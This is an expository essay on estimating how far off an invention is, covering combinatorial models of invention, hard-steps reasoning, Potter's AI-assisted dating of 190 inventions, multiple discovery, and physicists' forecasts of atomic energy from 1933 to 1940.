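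Packaging components into modules can also reduce the number of things someone can make. Fink and Teimouri imagine three children who each scoop a handful of pieces from a box of Lego. Eve has only single bricks, Frank has glued together pieces that often go together, and Grace has also glued pieces that go together only occasionally. Frank makes the most toys, because one of his modules can supply several pieces at once. Grace makes the fewest, because many of her modules belong to toys she can't finish. In the mathematical version, technologies are sets of components, and a formula gives the average number of technologies that someone with a random selection of n components can make. A module is "expanding" if adding it to the stock of components raises this number.

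They tested the model on 38,970 English words made from letters, 56,498 recipes made from ingredients, and 1,363 treatments that combine several drugs. Among combinations of up to five components, expanding modules were rare for letters (4,426 of 128,413) and ingredients (9,839 of about 65 million), but much more common for drugs (1,381 of 3,130). In all three fields, at least 96 percent of the expanding modules were themselves complete words, recipes or treatments. Adding the best pair as a new component 20 times in a row multiplied the number of things that could result from a selection by 2 to 28.

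Fink and Teimouri take this as support for the view that people build new technologies from whole existing ones. They describe their data as historical, but the test uses no dates. It shows that the letters of "ad" also occur in "bad", which is no evidence that anybody made "bad" from "ad". The result is better evidence about the structure of finished products than about the order in which people invented them. In the model, well-chosen modules bring distant technologies closer, while badly chosen ones slow the search by cluttering it.

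### Runaway growth and what prevents it

If inventions come from pairs of earlier inventions, it might seem that progress must accelerate without limit. Suppose every pair has the same small chance μ per year of yielding something new. The number of inventions N then grows at a rate proportional to the number of pairs, and so roughly to N²:

dN/dt = μN², which gives N(t) = 1 / (μ(t_s − t)).

Here each doubling of N takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and N becomes infinite at the date t_s, a point mathematicians call a singularity. If growth were proportional to N, it would be exponential, with a fixed doubling time.

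Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, fitted a slightly more general curve to the last part of the record of United States patents and got a singularity in 2027. No patent office can grant infinitely many patents, so the formula must stop applying by then. Solé and his co-authors warn that choosing which part of the series to use is hard, because economic conditions and the patent office's policies influence the numbers. The rate also followed different laws in earlier periods, growing roughly in proportion to N during the industrial revolution and then only with the square root of N until the 1990s. For the last period, the paper's text gives an exponent of about 2, as pairwise combination requires, but a figure caption gives 3/2.

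The simple model assumes that an invention remains equally useful for ever. Solé and colleagues replaced this with two kinds of ageing, in both of which an invention's age is the number of inventions that have come after it. In the first kind, usefulness fades ever more slowly, in proportion to age to the power −γ, so even very old inventions still contribute a little. If each new invention combines k earlier ones, runaway growth occurs only when

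k > 1 / (1 − γ).

For pairs, γ must be below one half. For triples it can be anything below two thirds, because richer combination compensates for faster ageing.

In the second kind, an invention's usefulness falls by a constant factor each time a fixed number of new ones arrives. Growth looks explosive at first, while nearly all inventions are still recent. Later, old inventions drop out of use as quickly as new ones arrive, so the usable stock levels off and the rate of invention becomes constant, however many inventions each new one combines. Solé and colleagues use a γ of 2 in a million for illustration, and at that value the usable stock levels off at the equivalent of 500,000 fully useful inventions.

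Which kind of ageing is realistic depends on what counts as using an old invention. Few inventors today work directly with the first triode valve, but they work with devices that descend from it. If finished units incorporate their predecessors, as in the GPS example, an old invention can keep contributing long after people stop referring to it, and a fixed ageing scale would overstate how much of its contribution is lost.

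Patents also suggest that a shortage of combinations has never held back invention. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) analysed United States patents granted from 1790 to 2010, using the codes the patent office assigns to classify what is new in each invention. Of these patents, 77 percent have at least two codes, and the share with only one fell from nearly half in the 19th century to about 12 percent in recent years. The introduction of new codes slowed sharply after about 1870, but the share of new patents that introduced a new combination of codes stayed at roughly 60 percent for almost two centuries. Meanwhile, the number of possible combinations grew far beyond the number tried. These figures fit Weitzman's view that the supply of combinations is ample and that people can process only a small part of it. However, they depend on the judgement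 of patent examiners, and the office reclassifies old patents whenever it adds a code.

The number of possible combinations can grow explosively without technology improving explosively, because most new combinations are worse than the best existing one. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, combines Weitzman's model of combinations with the idea that inventors draw from a range of qualities in which very good ideas are rare. If every subset of a group of ingredients is a recipe, and the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, then ten ingredients give about a thousand recipes, the best of which has an expected quality of 7.5. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, but the expected quality of the best rises only to 14.4. Doubling the ingredients squares the number of recipes but only roughly doubles the expected quality of the best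 one.

These models look alike at the start, which is a problem for anyone who extends past rates in a straight line, as Trapaucius did with the million years between fire and the bow. If inventions combine in pairs, the singularity is 100 years away and the present number of inventions is set at 1, the current rate is 0.01 a year. A straight line predicts 1.5 after 50 years and 1.9 after 90. The model gives 2 after 50 years, a difference an observer could dismiss as noise, but 10 after 90. If inventions instead age on a fixed scale, the straight line fails early but works well later, when an observer who had learned to expect acceleration would predict far too much. A record of past growth can't show which model applies unless it covers the period in which they differ. The number of inventions, N, also doesn't measure the distance to any particular device, because thousands of new inventions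 may include none of the parts that device still lacks.

### What a successful history hides

How long earlier steps took is not a reliable measure of difficulty when the people looking back are among the few who succeeded. Even if those steps took a few years each, similar steps ahead may not take about as long.

The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the hard-steps model in 1983, in an argument about how rarely intelligent life evolves. A step is hard if its expected duration is much longer than the time available, so that most who attempt it fail. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) compares such a step to throwing two sixes in a row with time for only a dozen throws. In 1998 Hanson concluded from the model that, among those who complete n hard steps within a window of length T, each step took about T/(n + 1) on average, however difficult it was, and the same amount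 of time was left over at the end.

If a step takes τ years on average, with τ much larger than the window T, the chance of completing it in any given year of work is about 1/τ, and is nearly the same in the first year of the window as in the last. For two such steps, all successful pairs of durations x and y, with x + y less than T, have about the same probability, proportional to 1/(τ₁τ₂). Making a step harder reduces all these probabilities by the same factor, so success becomes rarer but the distribution of durations among the successes doesn't change. In those successes, the two steps and the leftover time have the same distribution, so each takes up a third of the window on average.

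Consider many research programmes that each have money for 10 years and need two discoveries, one after the other. The first discovery takes 100 years on average and the second takes 10,000. The chance that a programme makes both in time is about

T² / (2 × τ₁ × τ₂) = 100 / (2 × 100 × 10,000) = 1 in 20,000.

In the rare programmes that succeed, the first discovery takes 3.3 years on average and the second 3.4, leaving 3.4 years of funding. A historian who studied only these programmes would conclude that the discoveries were equally difficult and each needed three or four years. If the second discovery also took 100 years on average, about 1 programme in 200 would succeed, and the successful ones would leave almost identical records.

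When all the steps are finished by a deadline, the time a step took reflects its difficulty only if the step was easy. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, gives the example of a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the cases where all five open in time, they take an average of 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, with 0.24 hours left over. The first two locks take about their usual time. The last two take the same average time, although one is ten times as hard as the other.

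The steps are equally spaced only on average. In the research programme example, the standard deviation of each duration is about 2.4 years, so a single successful history may look quite irregular. Equal spacing also requires the chance of success per year to stay roughly constant. If the number of researchers keeps growing, the steps are evenly spaced in person-years of work rather than calendar years, and the later ones come faster. A successful history could then show steady acceleration even though every step was unlikely.

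A step can also require several ingredients that accumulate in parallel. *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes a hypothetical species that needs one particular kind of stomach, one kind of eye and so on, while evolution adds kinds to each "menu" at random. With m menus, the chance of having all the right kinds grows with the m-th power of time, as it would for m hard steps. The record would show steady progress on every menu, yet the right combination could remain very unlikely. A reader objected that evolution doesn't choose from menus. The description fits engineers better, since they pick parts from a catalogue, and a growing catalogue may still lack an alloy that a design requires.

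### Counting hard steps from the record

A history of hard steps gives some information about how many there were, because n of them finish on average after n/(n + 1) of the window. Carter first assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for about 10 billion years. Intelligent life appeared after about 5 billion, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later estimates of the Sun's effect on the climate left only about 1 billion more years, and Carter's revised window of 6 billion pointed to between four and eight steps. Watson (2008), who extended the same model, gave a best guess of four. The shorter window was the main reason for the higher count, but new fossil evidence also contributed. The origin of life had seemed a plausible first step of two when people dated it to a little over 2 billion years after the Earth formed, but Carter reports that apparent remains of much older bacteria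 then counted against that version. Applying this method to technology would require knowing how long the builders could have kept trying, which is rarely on record.

The model may also be wrong about why the steps took so long. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may have been no hard steps. For most of the Earth's history, for example, the air contained too little oxygen for large animals. On this view, each stage was reasonably likely once the environment allowed it, and slow geological changes determined the timing. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter's model. Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that they leave the spacing unexplained. The major transitions are roughly evenly spaced, and the time left before the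 Earth becomes uninhabitable is about as long as the gaps between them, which he considers a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps.

In the history of inventions, a long gap before a device appeared may mean that the last step was very hard, or that it was easy but a prerequisite arrived late. We can distinguish these explanations if we know when each prerequisite became available, but not from the dates of the completed inventions alone.

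A success is evidence that a discovery was easy only if the observer might not have seen one. In the example of the research programmes, suppose an investor picks one programme at random before it begins, and it succeeds. Its success favours the easier version of the second discovery by about a hundred to one, because success is about a hundred times as likely if that version is true. If the investor instead hears of the programme only because it succeeded, and would have heard of some successful programme in either case, the success favours neither version. Humans are in the second position when they ask how likely their own rise from bows to nuclear weapons was, because a species that never got beyond bows would not be asking. Trapaucius had chosen his planet in advance, so a bomb on it would have given him evidence that such species often build one.

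## How long inventions have waited once they were possible

The hourglass seems to have appeared about thirteen centuries after its last prerequisite. If delays like that are common, even a complete list of a technology's missing prerequisites is little help in estimating when it will arrive. In 2026, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, tried to find out how common they are. He asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, how much earlier people could have built each of 190 major inventions.

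### Potter's study of 190 inventions

The inventions date from 1800 to 1970. Potter had compiled the list for an earlier study, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions with a profound and lasting effect on the whole world. For each, he asked when a skilled team with five years to work could first have produced a working example.

The answer is two dates. The "earliest plausible" date is the first at which such a team might have succeeded. The later "earliest straightforward" date is the first at which the team could have succeeded without unusual difficulty. In both cases the team already wants to build the device and has the time to do it, so the delay between either date and the actual invention shows roughly how long real people took to have the idea, find the money and do the work.

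Potter obtained dates for 166 of the 190 inventions:

- 64 percent (about 106) appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date.
- 90 percent (about 149) appeared within 50 years of the earliest straightforward date.
- 18 percent (about 30) came more than 100 years after they were first plausible, and eight of these came more than 1,000 years after.
- Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, 75 percent came within 10 years of the straightforward date.

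Only about one invention in twenty on this list therefore waited as long as the hourglass did. The economist Alex Tabarrok discusses the study in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* and finds it reassuring that people usually invent useful things soon after they become possible.

The aeroplane was invented relatively soon after it became possible. Its engine has to lift its own weight as well as the aircraft and the pilot, so it needs a lot of power for its weight. Engines that met this requirement appeared around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for powered flight. The Wright brothers flew about 15 years later, in 1903.

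The turbojet was not possible until engineers had efficient compressors and heat-resistant alloys. The engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and passes the hot gas through a turbine that drives the compressor. Only the energy left over can push an aircraft. Suppose a perfect compressor would need 50 units of work and a perfect turbine would extract 100 units from the gas. If both machines are 70 percent efficient, the compressor needs 71 units and the turbine supplies 70, so the engine can't keep itself running. At 85 percent, the compressor needs 59 units and the turbine supplies 85, which leaves 26 for propulsion.

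Hotter gas also helps, if the turbine blades can survive it. If a perfect turbine could extract 120 units, the engine with 70 percent efficiency would have 13 units to spare. Better alloys can thus make up for a worse compressor. An analyst who listed "compressor" and "alloy" as two missing items would have to say how good each needed to be, which depends on how good the other is.

### How far to trust the figures

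All of the dates come from one AI model, Claude. Its training data includes histories that explain why each invention appeared when it did, which may pull its estimates towards the real dates and make the waits look short. The data also describes how the finished devices work, which may make inventing them look easier than it was and make the estimates too early. Potter published the full prompt and the output for every invention, so specialists can dispute individual dates, but the output alone doesn't show which error is larger.

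The 24 inventions without dates matter less. The share of inventions made within 50 years of first being plausible would fall from 64 to 56 percent if all 24 had waited longer than that, and rise to 68 percent if none had.

A more serious problem is that the list contains only things that somebody eventually invented. Suppose 100 devices become possible in 1950, and inventors build half of them within 20 years and the other half after 500 years. A list that ends in 1970 includes only the first half, so it shows no wait longer than 20 years. This distorts the figures for the 20th century most, because a device that became possible in 1930 can't appear on the list with a wait of more than 40 years. The cut-off could account for part of the apparent speed of recent invention.

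Using working examples as the standard has the opposite effect. A team might produce one light bulb that glows for an hour long before anyone could make bulbs worth buying. If the recorded date of an invention is that of the first useful version, the measured wait includes time spent making the device cheap and reliable.

Potter also measures the wait only from the point when all the prerequisites exist. An observer in 1800 who correctly identified a light engine as the missing prerequisite for an aeroplane would have waited about 80 years for that engine. Potter's figure for the aeroplane covers only the last 15 years or so of the total wait. His results support the inference that a device will soon exist once all its prerequisites do, at least for important inventions in recent times. They don't show how long a missing prerequisite will take to arrive, which was most of the wait in this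 example.

### When an invention is late

An estimate of how long an invention waited is only as reliable as the claim that nothing it needed was missing. Jason Crawford sets a strict standard for such claims in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, an essay on The Roots of Progress, his blog about the history of technology. Anyone who thinks that people could have made something much earlier has to examine every part, material and manufacturing process, not just the main components, and rule out each one as the obstacle.

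Crawford learned this from his own work on the bicycle. He had described its early 19th-century forerunner, the draisine, as a wooden frame with iron tyres, both ancient materials. The writer Nick Szabo pointed out that the draisine reportedly also had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that may have been essential for reducing friction. If it was essential, the wait for the draisine could be centuries shorter than the wood and iron alone would imply.

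Crawford is also careful about the idea that the ancient world had a steam engine. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described the aeolipile, a device spun by steam. According to one analysis he cites, James Watt's 18th-century engine produced a quarter of a million times as much turning force. Both devices ran on steam, but the aeolipile was too weak to pump water out of a mine.

Crawford's best example of an invention that had to wait for another is the electronic computer. People badly wanted fast calculation, especially during the Second World War, and had already built several machines that worked. The Harvard Mark I, which used magnetic relays, was probably not much faster than a person with a mechanical calculator. ENIAC, which Presper Eckert and John Mauchly completed in 1945, used vacuum tubes and multiplied more than 2,000 times as fast. Crawford concludes that a practical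 computer was impossible before the invention of the vacuum tube amplifier in 1907. He is less sure whether it also had to wait for more reliable tubes. The length of the wait depends on that question, which engineers might still dispute even though the case is well documented.

Some inventions still look late after this kind of scrutiny. In *Is Innovation in Human Nature?*, the historian Anton Howes discusses one example, the flying shuttle. Weavers used to pass the shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, from hand to hand. In 1733 John Kay put a wooden box on each side of the loom to catch the shuttle and attached a string so that the weaver could jerk it across. People had been weaving for about five thousand years by then. In a passage quoted by Capitalism Magazine, Howes adds that the device needed no new materials, science or special skill. Strictly applied, Crawford's rule would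 still require checking, for instance, whether earlier thread could withstand the faster movement.

According to Tabarrok's summary of Potter's results, the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete were invented very much later than they could have been, and the Jacquard loom and canning somewhat less so. Reinforced concrete may rank as so late partly because an invention counts as possible once someone could have built a working example. A team could have buried iron bars in concrete as a demonstration even if iron was too expensive for ordinary building. That explanation doesn't fit anaesthesia well, because even a crude and costly version would have been obviously useful to patients.

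In a later essay, *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Crawford (2022) adds that an invention must be not only technically possible but also worth its cost to somebody willing to pay. Once both conditions are met, the wait depends on how many people do research, how quickly they communicate, how large the market is and whether custom discourages the work. He notes that people in the 1600s still frowned on labour-saving devices, which may be relevant to the flying shuttle. He expects waits of some years for recent inventions, several decades for those in the 18th and 19th centuries, and centuries for earlier ones. The gap of more than 50 years between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's seems normal to him.

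The bicycle's late arrival no longer surprises Crawford either, because manufacturing techniques and market size explain most of it. He also used to wonder why navies didn't signal with flags until the late 1700s. Then Howes pointed out that sailors needed telescopes on board to make out distant flags, so the wait should be counted from a much later date.

Crawford says he can't immediately think of a gap his model fails to explain. One reader replied that social conditions could explain any delay, so the model seems impossible to refute. The objection is fair as long as Crawford gives no numbers for these conditions. A forecaster would have to estimate the market and the strength of custom beforehand, whereas Crawford can look for them after he knows how long the delay was.

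### Several inventors at once

If inventions usually follow soon after their last prerequisite, different people should often make the same invention independently, since they all gain access to that prerequisite at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. One is the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office within hours of each other in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist, though nobody can know them in advance.

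In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton attached two conditions to this near-inevitability. The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and a good number of investigators must be paying attention to the problem. The distance argument usually examines only the first condition.

A list of coincidences can't show how frequent they are, as the economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out. He therefore looks for studies with a known total:

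- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project is about 2.5 percent.
- In structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein model before publication, more than one team had worked independently on 2.9 percent of the proteins.
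- The United States patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014. That amounts to about 0.02 percent of the successful applications from the period.

These rates imply long waits for most ideas. If a researcher drops a project and the chance that someone else will publish the result is 2 to 3 percent a year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years. This assumes the yearly chance stays constant, but new knowledge may make an idea easier to find.

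More people work on major inventions. In Potter's earlier study, 105 of the 190 inventions had more than one effort behind them, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. People in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first operated his in America. The higher rate probably reflects the importance of the problems, so a short wait is more credible for a device that many people want than for an obscure one.

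The figure of 105 also includes people who only described a workable idea, which can happen before the prerequisites exist. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs filed its own, but he almost certainly couldn't have built it with the materials of the time. The 72 successes and near-successes are better evidence about waiting times, though in many cases Potter had to judge whether the inventors had worked independently.

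A simple calculation connects the number of multiple inventions with the length of the wait. Suppose that independent successes occur at random, on average once every m years from the moment a device becomes possible. The chance that a second success follows within five years of the first is then

1 − e^(−5/m).

The chance that a second inventor succeeds independently within five years of the first is 39 percent if inventions wait an average of 10 years once they are possible, and 2.5 percent if they wait an average of 200 years. Frequent near-ties would therefore point to short waits, provided that inventors were just as likely to succeed in earlier decades as when the first success came.

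Anaesthesia shows how badly that assumption can fail. Ogburn and Thomas list five people who used ether as an anaesthetic between 1842 and 1846, yet in Potter's study anaesthesia is among the inventions that arrived longest after they became possible. If Potter's dating is right, something other than the arrival of the last tool or material led several people to try it at once in the 1840s. A cluster of inventors shows that conditions had recently become favourable, but the change may have been a new idea or new interest in the problem, long after the invention became possible.

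### The historical tech tree

Étienne Fortier-Dubois's historical tech tree, a diagram of real inventions from stone tools to robotaxis, might seem to offer a direct measure of distance. It contained over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections when he described it in Asterisk. By July 2025 it had grown to 1,919 technologies and 2,239 connections, according to a count quoted in *Historical Tech Tree* (Downes, 2025).

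An entry gets its own point (or node) only if it is knowledge that people created intentionally for a practical purpose and put into physical form, and only if it provides a new capability. The first car (1885) and the hybrid electric car (1900) therefore have nodes, but an ordinary new model doesn't. Fortier-Dubois uses the oldest known evidence for early inventions and prefers the first practical version for recent ones. When several people invented the same thing, he usually shows only the first.

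Any measurement of waiting time depends on which event counts as the invention. The light-emitting diode could date from 1927, when Oleg Losev made a working one, from 1962, when two American companies reinvented it, or from 1968, when Hewlett-Packard produced practical displays. The choice changes the wait by up to 41 years, nearly as long as the 50 years within which Potter counts an invention as prompt.

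As with the hourglass, the number of steps depends on the choice of nodes. Fortier-Dubois traces a four-step path from silk to artificial silk, cellophane, Scotch tape and then graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that researchers isolated in 2004 using the tape. Artificial silk and cellophane are made in very similar ways, so another compiler might treat them as one technology and count three steps. A compiler who gave adhesives a separate node would count five.

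Many of the connections are not prerequisites. The project's own description, reproduced in beSpacific's *Historical tech tree*, also counts improvements and inspirations as connections. For example, the Colt revolver inspired an astronomer's rotating camera in 1874, which influenced the first movie cameras, but making a film did not require a revolver.

The tree also leaves out many real prerequisites. It averages only a little more than one connection per technology, although the hourglass needed three things and the turbojet needed both compressors and alloys. One reader complained that the gas turbine, the type of engine that includes the turbojet, appeared in the tree with nothing leading to it. To measure distances with such a diagram, someone would have to remove every connection that records only influence and add every part, material and process that each device needs. For past inventions,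 that means repeating Crawford's examination for every technology in the tree. Nobody can examine an unbuilt device this way, because there is no finished example to take apart.

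## How near the first atomic bomb looked, 1933 to 1945

For four decades before the first nuclear explosion, on 16 July 1945, physicists recorded how far away they thought the use of atomic energy was. Their speeches, letters and notebooks show what the people closest to the technology already had at each stage and what they thought was missing.

### 1933 to 1938: an item missing from the list

By 1933 physicists knew that the nucleus, the tiny core of an atom, can hold about a million times as much energy as the same weight of chemical fuel, but they could release it only from single atoms. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei at Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, using a machine to fire protons (positively charged particles) at them. James Chadwick identified the neutron there the same year, a particle that nuclei don't repel because it has no charge.

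On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, spoke about atomic power to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as saying that anyone who expected to use it "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. That was correct in 1933, but other versions drop the condition. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in the journal Nature, calls such expectations "the merest moonshine", and the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) told New Zealand readers that experiments had disposed of the hope. A biography published in 1939 has Rutherford adding that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use, a forecast that proved wrong.

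Rutherford doubted that splitting atoms could supply useful energy because so few of the protons fired at them caused a split. In a 1936 lecture, he put the rate at about one in 100 million. A lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts (a very small unit of energy) when it splits, so a machine firing protons of one million electronvolts would use about six million times as much energy as the splits released.

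Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators in Berkeley, replied that this was "purely a matter of marksmanship" and that he would keep trying to improve his aim. Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, agreed with Rutherford. All three were measuring the distance along the same route, building better machines for hitting nuclei, which never led to a source of power.

Badash and colleagues report that in 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected usable atomic energy to come after travel to the moon, but it came about a quarter of a century before. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought in 1922 that atomic energy was inevitable but might take a hundred years. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr said in January 1936 that the goal seemed to become more remote as knowledge of nuclear reactions advanced. This was reasonable for the reactions he knew about, because each new measurement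 made it clearer that they would not provide usable energy. But those measurements gave no information about reactions that nobody had noticed yet.

Leo Szilard was not yet a nuclear physicist when he read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls realizing as he crossed a street that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could keep a reaction going by itself. Accurately aiming particles at nuclei would then no longer be necessary, because each reaction would supply the neutrons for the next.

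In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on such a chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. That year the physicist Lev Landau similarly said that anyone who found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them would be "all set". Both men knew what the one missing element had to do, but they didn't know which element it was, or whether any element did it.

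Szilard spent years looking for an element that could sustain a chain reaction. He first considered beryllium, because its published weight suggested that it had enough energy to break up into helium and a neutron. In an interview published by Web of Stories, Edward Teller explains that one neutron in beryllium is so loosely bound that Szilard thought nothing was holding it. In fact beryllium is stable, and the published weight of helium was wrong. Szilard's 1934 patent application also named uranium and thorium as elements with excess energy, but he didn't pursue them.

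Szilard then proposed testing all 92 known elements. He estimated the cost at £2,000, about $10,000 at the time, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the money. In 1938 Szilard tested indium, another wrong element. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

By then, experimenters had been splitting uranium nuclei in two for more than four years without realizing it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome fired neutrons at one element after another. Uranium became radioactive in several ways at once, which they took as a sign that they had made new elements heavier than uranium. Between 1935 and 1938, chemists in Berlin and Paris tried to identify as many as sixteen sources of this radioactivity and attributed ten of them to new elements.

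Badash and colleagues find almost no speculation before 1939 that heavy nuclei might split, but at least one exception was published. In September 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack objected that Fermi had compared his products only with elements close to uranium. She suggested that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces, which would be isotopes (varieties) of much lighter known elements. She had no experiment or mechanism to support this, and nobody followed it up. Her suggestion went against four decades of research, in which physicists had seen nuclei lose only small fragments.

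In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, and Frisch named the process fission. The essential tools for the experiment, a neutron source and a standard method of chemical separation, were already available in 1934.

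When Frisch told Bohr about fission, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Once other laboratories knew about the effect, they needed only days to see it. Frisch detected the energetic fragments on 13 January 1939, a group at Columbia did so on 25 January, and two more American laboratories on 28 January. Luis Alvarez, in Berkeley, read the news and saw the fragments on his own instruments the next day. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer had just claimed to prove to him that fission was impossible, but within hours of seeing the evidence, Oppenheimer was talking about bombs.

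According to Badash and colleagues, forecasters had discounted atomic power because no scientist was prepared to believe that an atom could lose large pieces. The optimists hadn't foreseen this either, since they expected existing processes to become more efficient. Both groups were measuring distance on a tech tree that lacked the decisive technology, so neither could have counted the steps correctly.

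### 1939: possible, but for the next generation

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, it releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few electronvolts in a chemical reaction. It also releases two or three neutrons. If these split further nuclei, the reaction can grow by itself. If each fission causes two more, about 10^24 nuclei will have split after 80 doublings, which is roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

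Impurities absorb some neutrons before they can split a nucleus, and others escape through the surface. Each fission releases 2.5 neutrons on average, so more than 40 percent of them must cause another fission for the reaction to grow. Doubling the width of a lump multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes from a larger lump. The critical mass is the amount of material at which each fission causes one more on average.

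In January 1939 nobody had shown that fission releases neutrons. Szilard, now in New York, thought it must, and he wanted physicists to keep the subject secret from Germany. He asked Rabi to speak to Fermi, who had moved to Columbia. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked why, he said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and put the chance at ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

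Szilard recalled the exchange more than twenty years later, so the figure may not be exact. It also refers to a chain reaction, which is only one of the things a bomb needs. But the disagreement illustrates the difference between the weak and the strong conclusion, because Szilard and Rabi needed only a chance too large to ignore, while Fermi was talking about what was likely. *Fermi and Szilard* quotes Szilard's later comment that he and Fermi rarely disagreed about science, but disagreed from the start about how to act with a war approaching.

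It took about a month to settle whether uranium emits neutrons when it splits. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from England to make a source of slow neutrons. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn saw fast neutrons coming from uranium after a single afternoon's work. Fermi had put the chance of such neutrons at ten percent. The experiment made them almost certain, and it cost very little.

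The remaining obstacle, separating uranium's isotopes, looked far larger. Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. Bohr had suggested in February that slow neutrons split only the lighter one, uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of the total. Isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry can't separate them. Producing a kilogram of uranium-235 requires at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium and some way of sorting it atom by atom.

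Bohr discussed this with colleagues in Princeton on 16 April 1939 and concluded that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". Two weeks later he told a meeting in Washington that pure uranium-235 could, in theory, destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. Bohr thus had no doubt that a bomb was physically possible. He thought that only a few steps remained, but that they would take an enormous effort.

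Nobody knew how much material a bomb would need, and guesses varied widely:

- Oppenheimer wrote in February that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound might well blow itself up.
- Szilard thought in March that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane but could go by boat. The letter that Albert Einstein signed for President Roosevelt in August repeats this.
- In April Wendell Furry of Harvard talked about a mass of uranium-235 a yard across. A sphere of that size would weigh more than seven tonnes.

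Badash and colleagues conclude that most nuclear physicists in 1939 considered the weapon a matter for the next generation. They doubted that anyone could separate enough uranium-235, or bring a large mass of it together fast enough. Many joined the research partly to establish that a bomb was impossible, because if one was possible, Hitler might get it first.

In Britain, George Thomson of Imperial College thought a power source had an even chance of working and an explosive had a much smaller chance. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, believed nobody could make a bomb. Frederick Lindemann, who usually disagreed with Tizard, had Winston Churchill pass on the same opinion to the minister responsible for the air force. By the autumn, British uranium research was in danger of ending.

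Frisch was sceptical at first for a different reason. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction to him, he answered that fission could not release enough neutrons to sustain one, because otherwise the world's deposits of uranium ore would no longer exist. Years earlier, Rutherford had similarly assured a friend that if atoms could be made to release their energy, it would have happened long ago on such an old planet. As Nielsen argued about dangerous inventions, what has happened by accident is poor evidence about what people can do on purpose. A chain reaction had also happened by accident, since French scientists discovered in 1972 that ore at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained one about two billion years ago.

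### The calculation of 1940

By early 1940 Frisch was working in Birmingham with Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany. They asked how much uranium-235 a bomb would need if the material were pure and fast neutrons carried the reaction. Earlier estimates in tonnes, such as Francis Perrin's 1939 figure of about 40, were for natural uranium. Peierls had also published a formula for the critical mass in 1939. He had worried about drawing attention to the subject, but went ahead once he was convinced that a chain reaction in natural uranium was very unlikely.

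Frisch and Peierls put the critical size at "about one pound" in their memorandum, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces. They expected that making a bomb would take a few hundred pounds of natural uranium. They admitted that methods of separating isotopes were slow and that nobody had yet used the new ones on uranium. But they called the difficulties "by no means insuperable" and the cost "certainly not prohibitive", although they said in the same sentence that they couldn't estimate the cost reliably.

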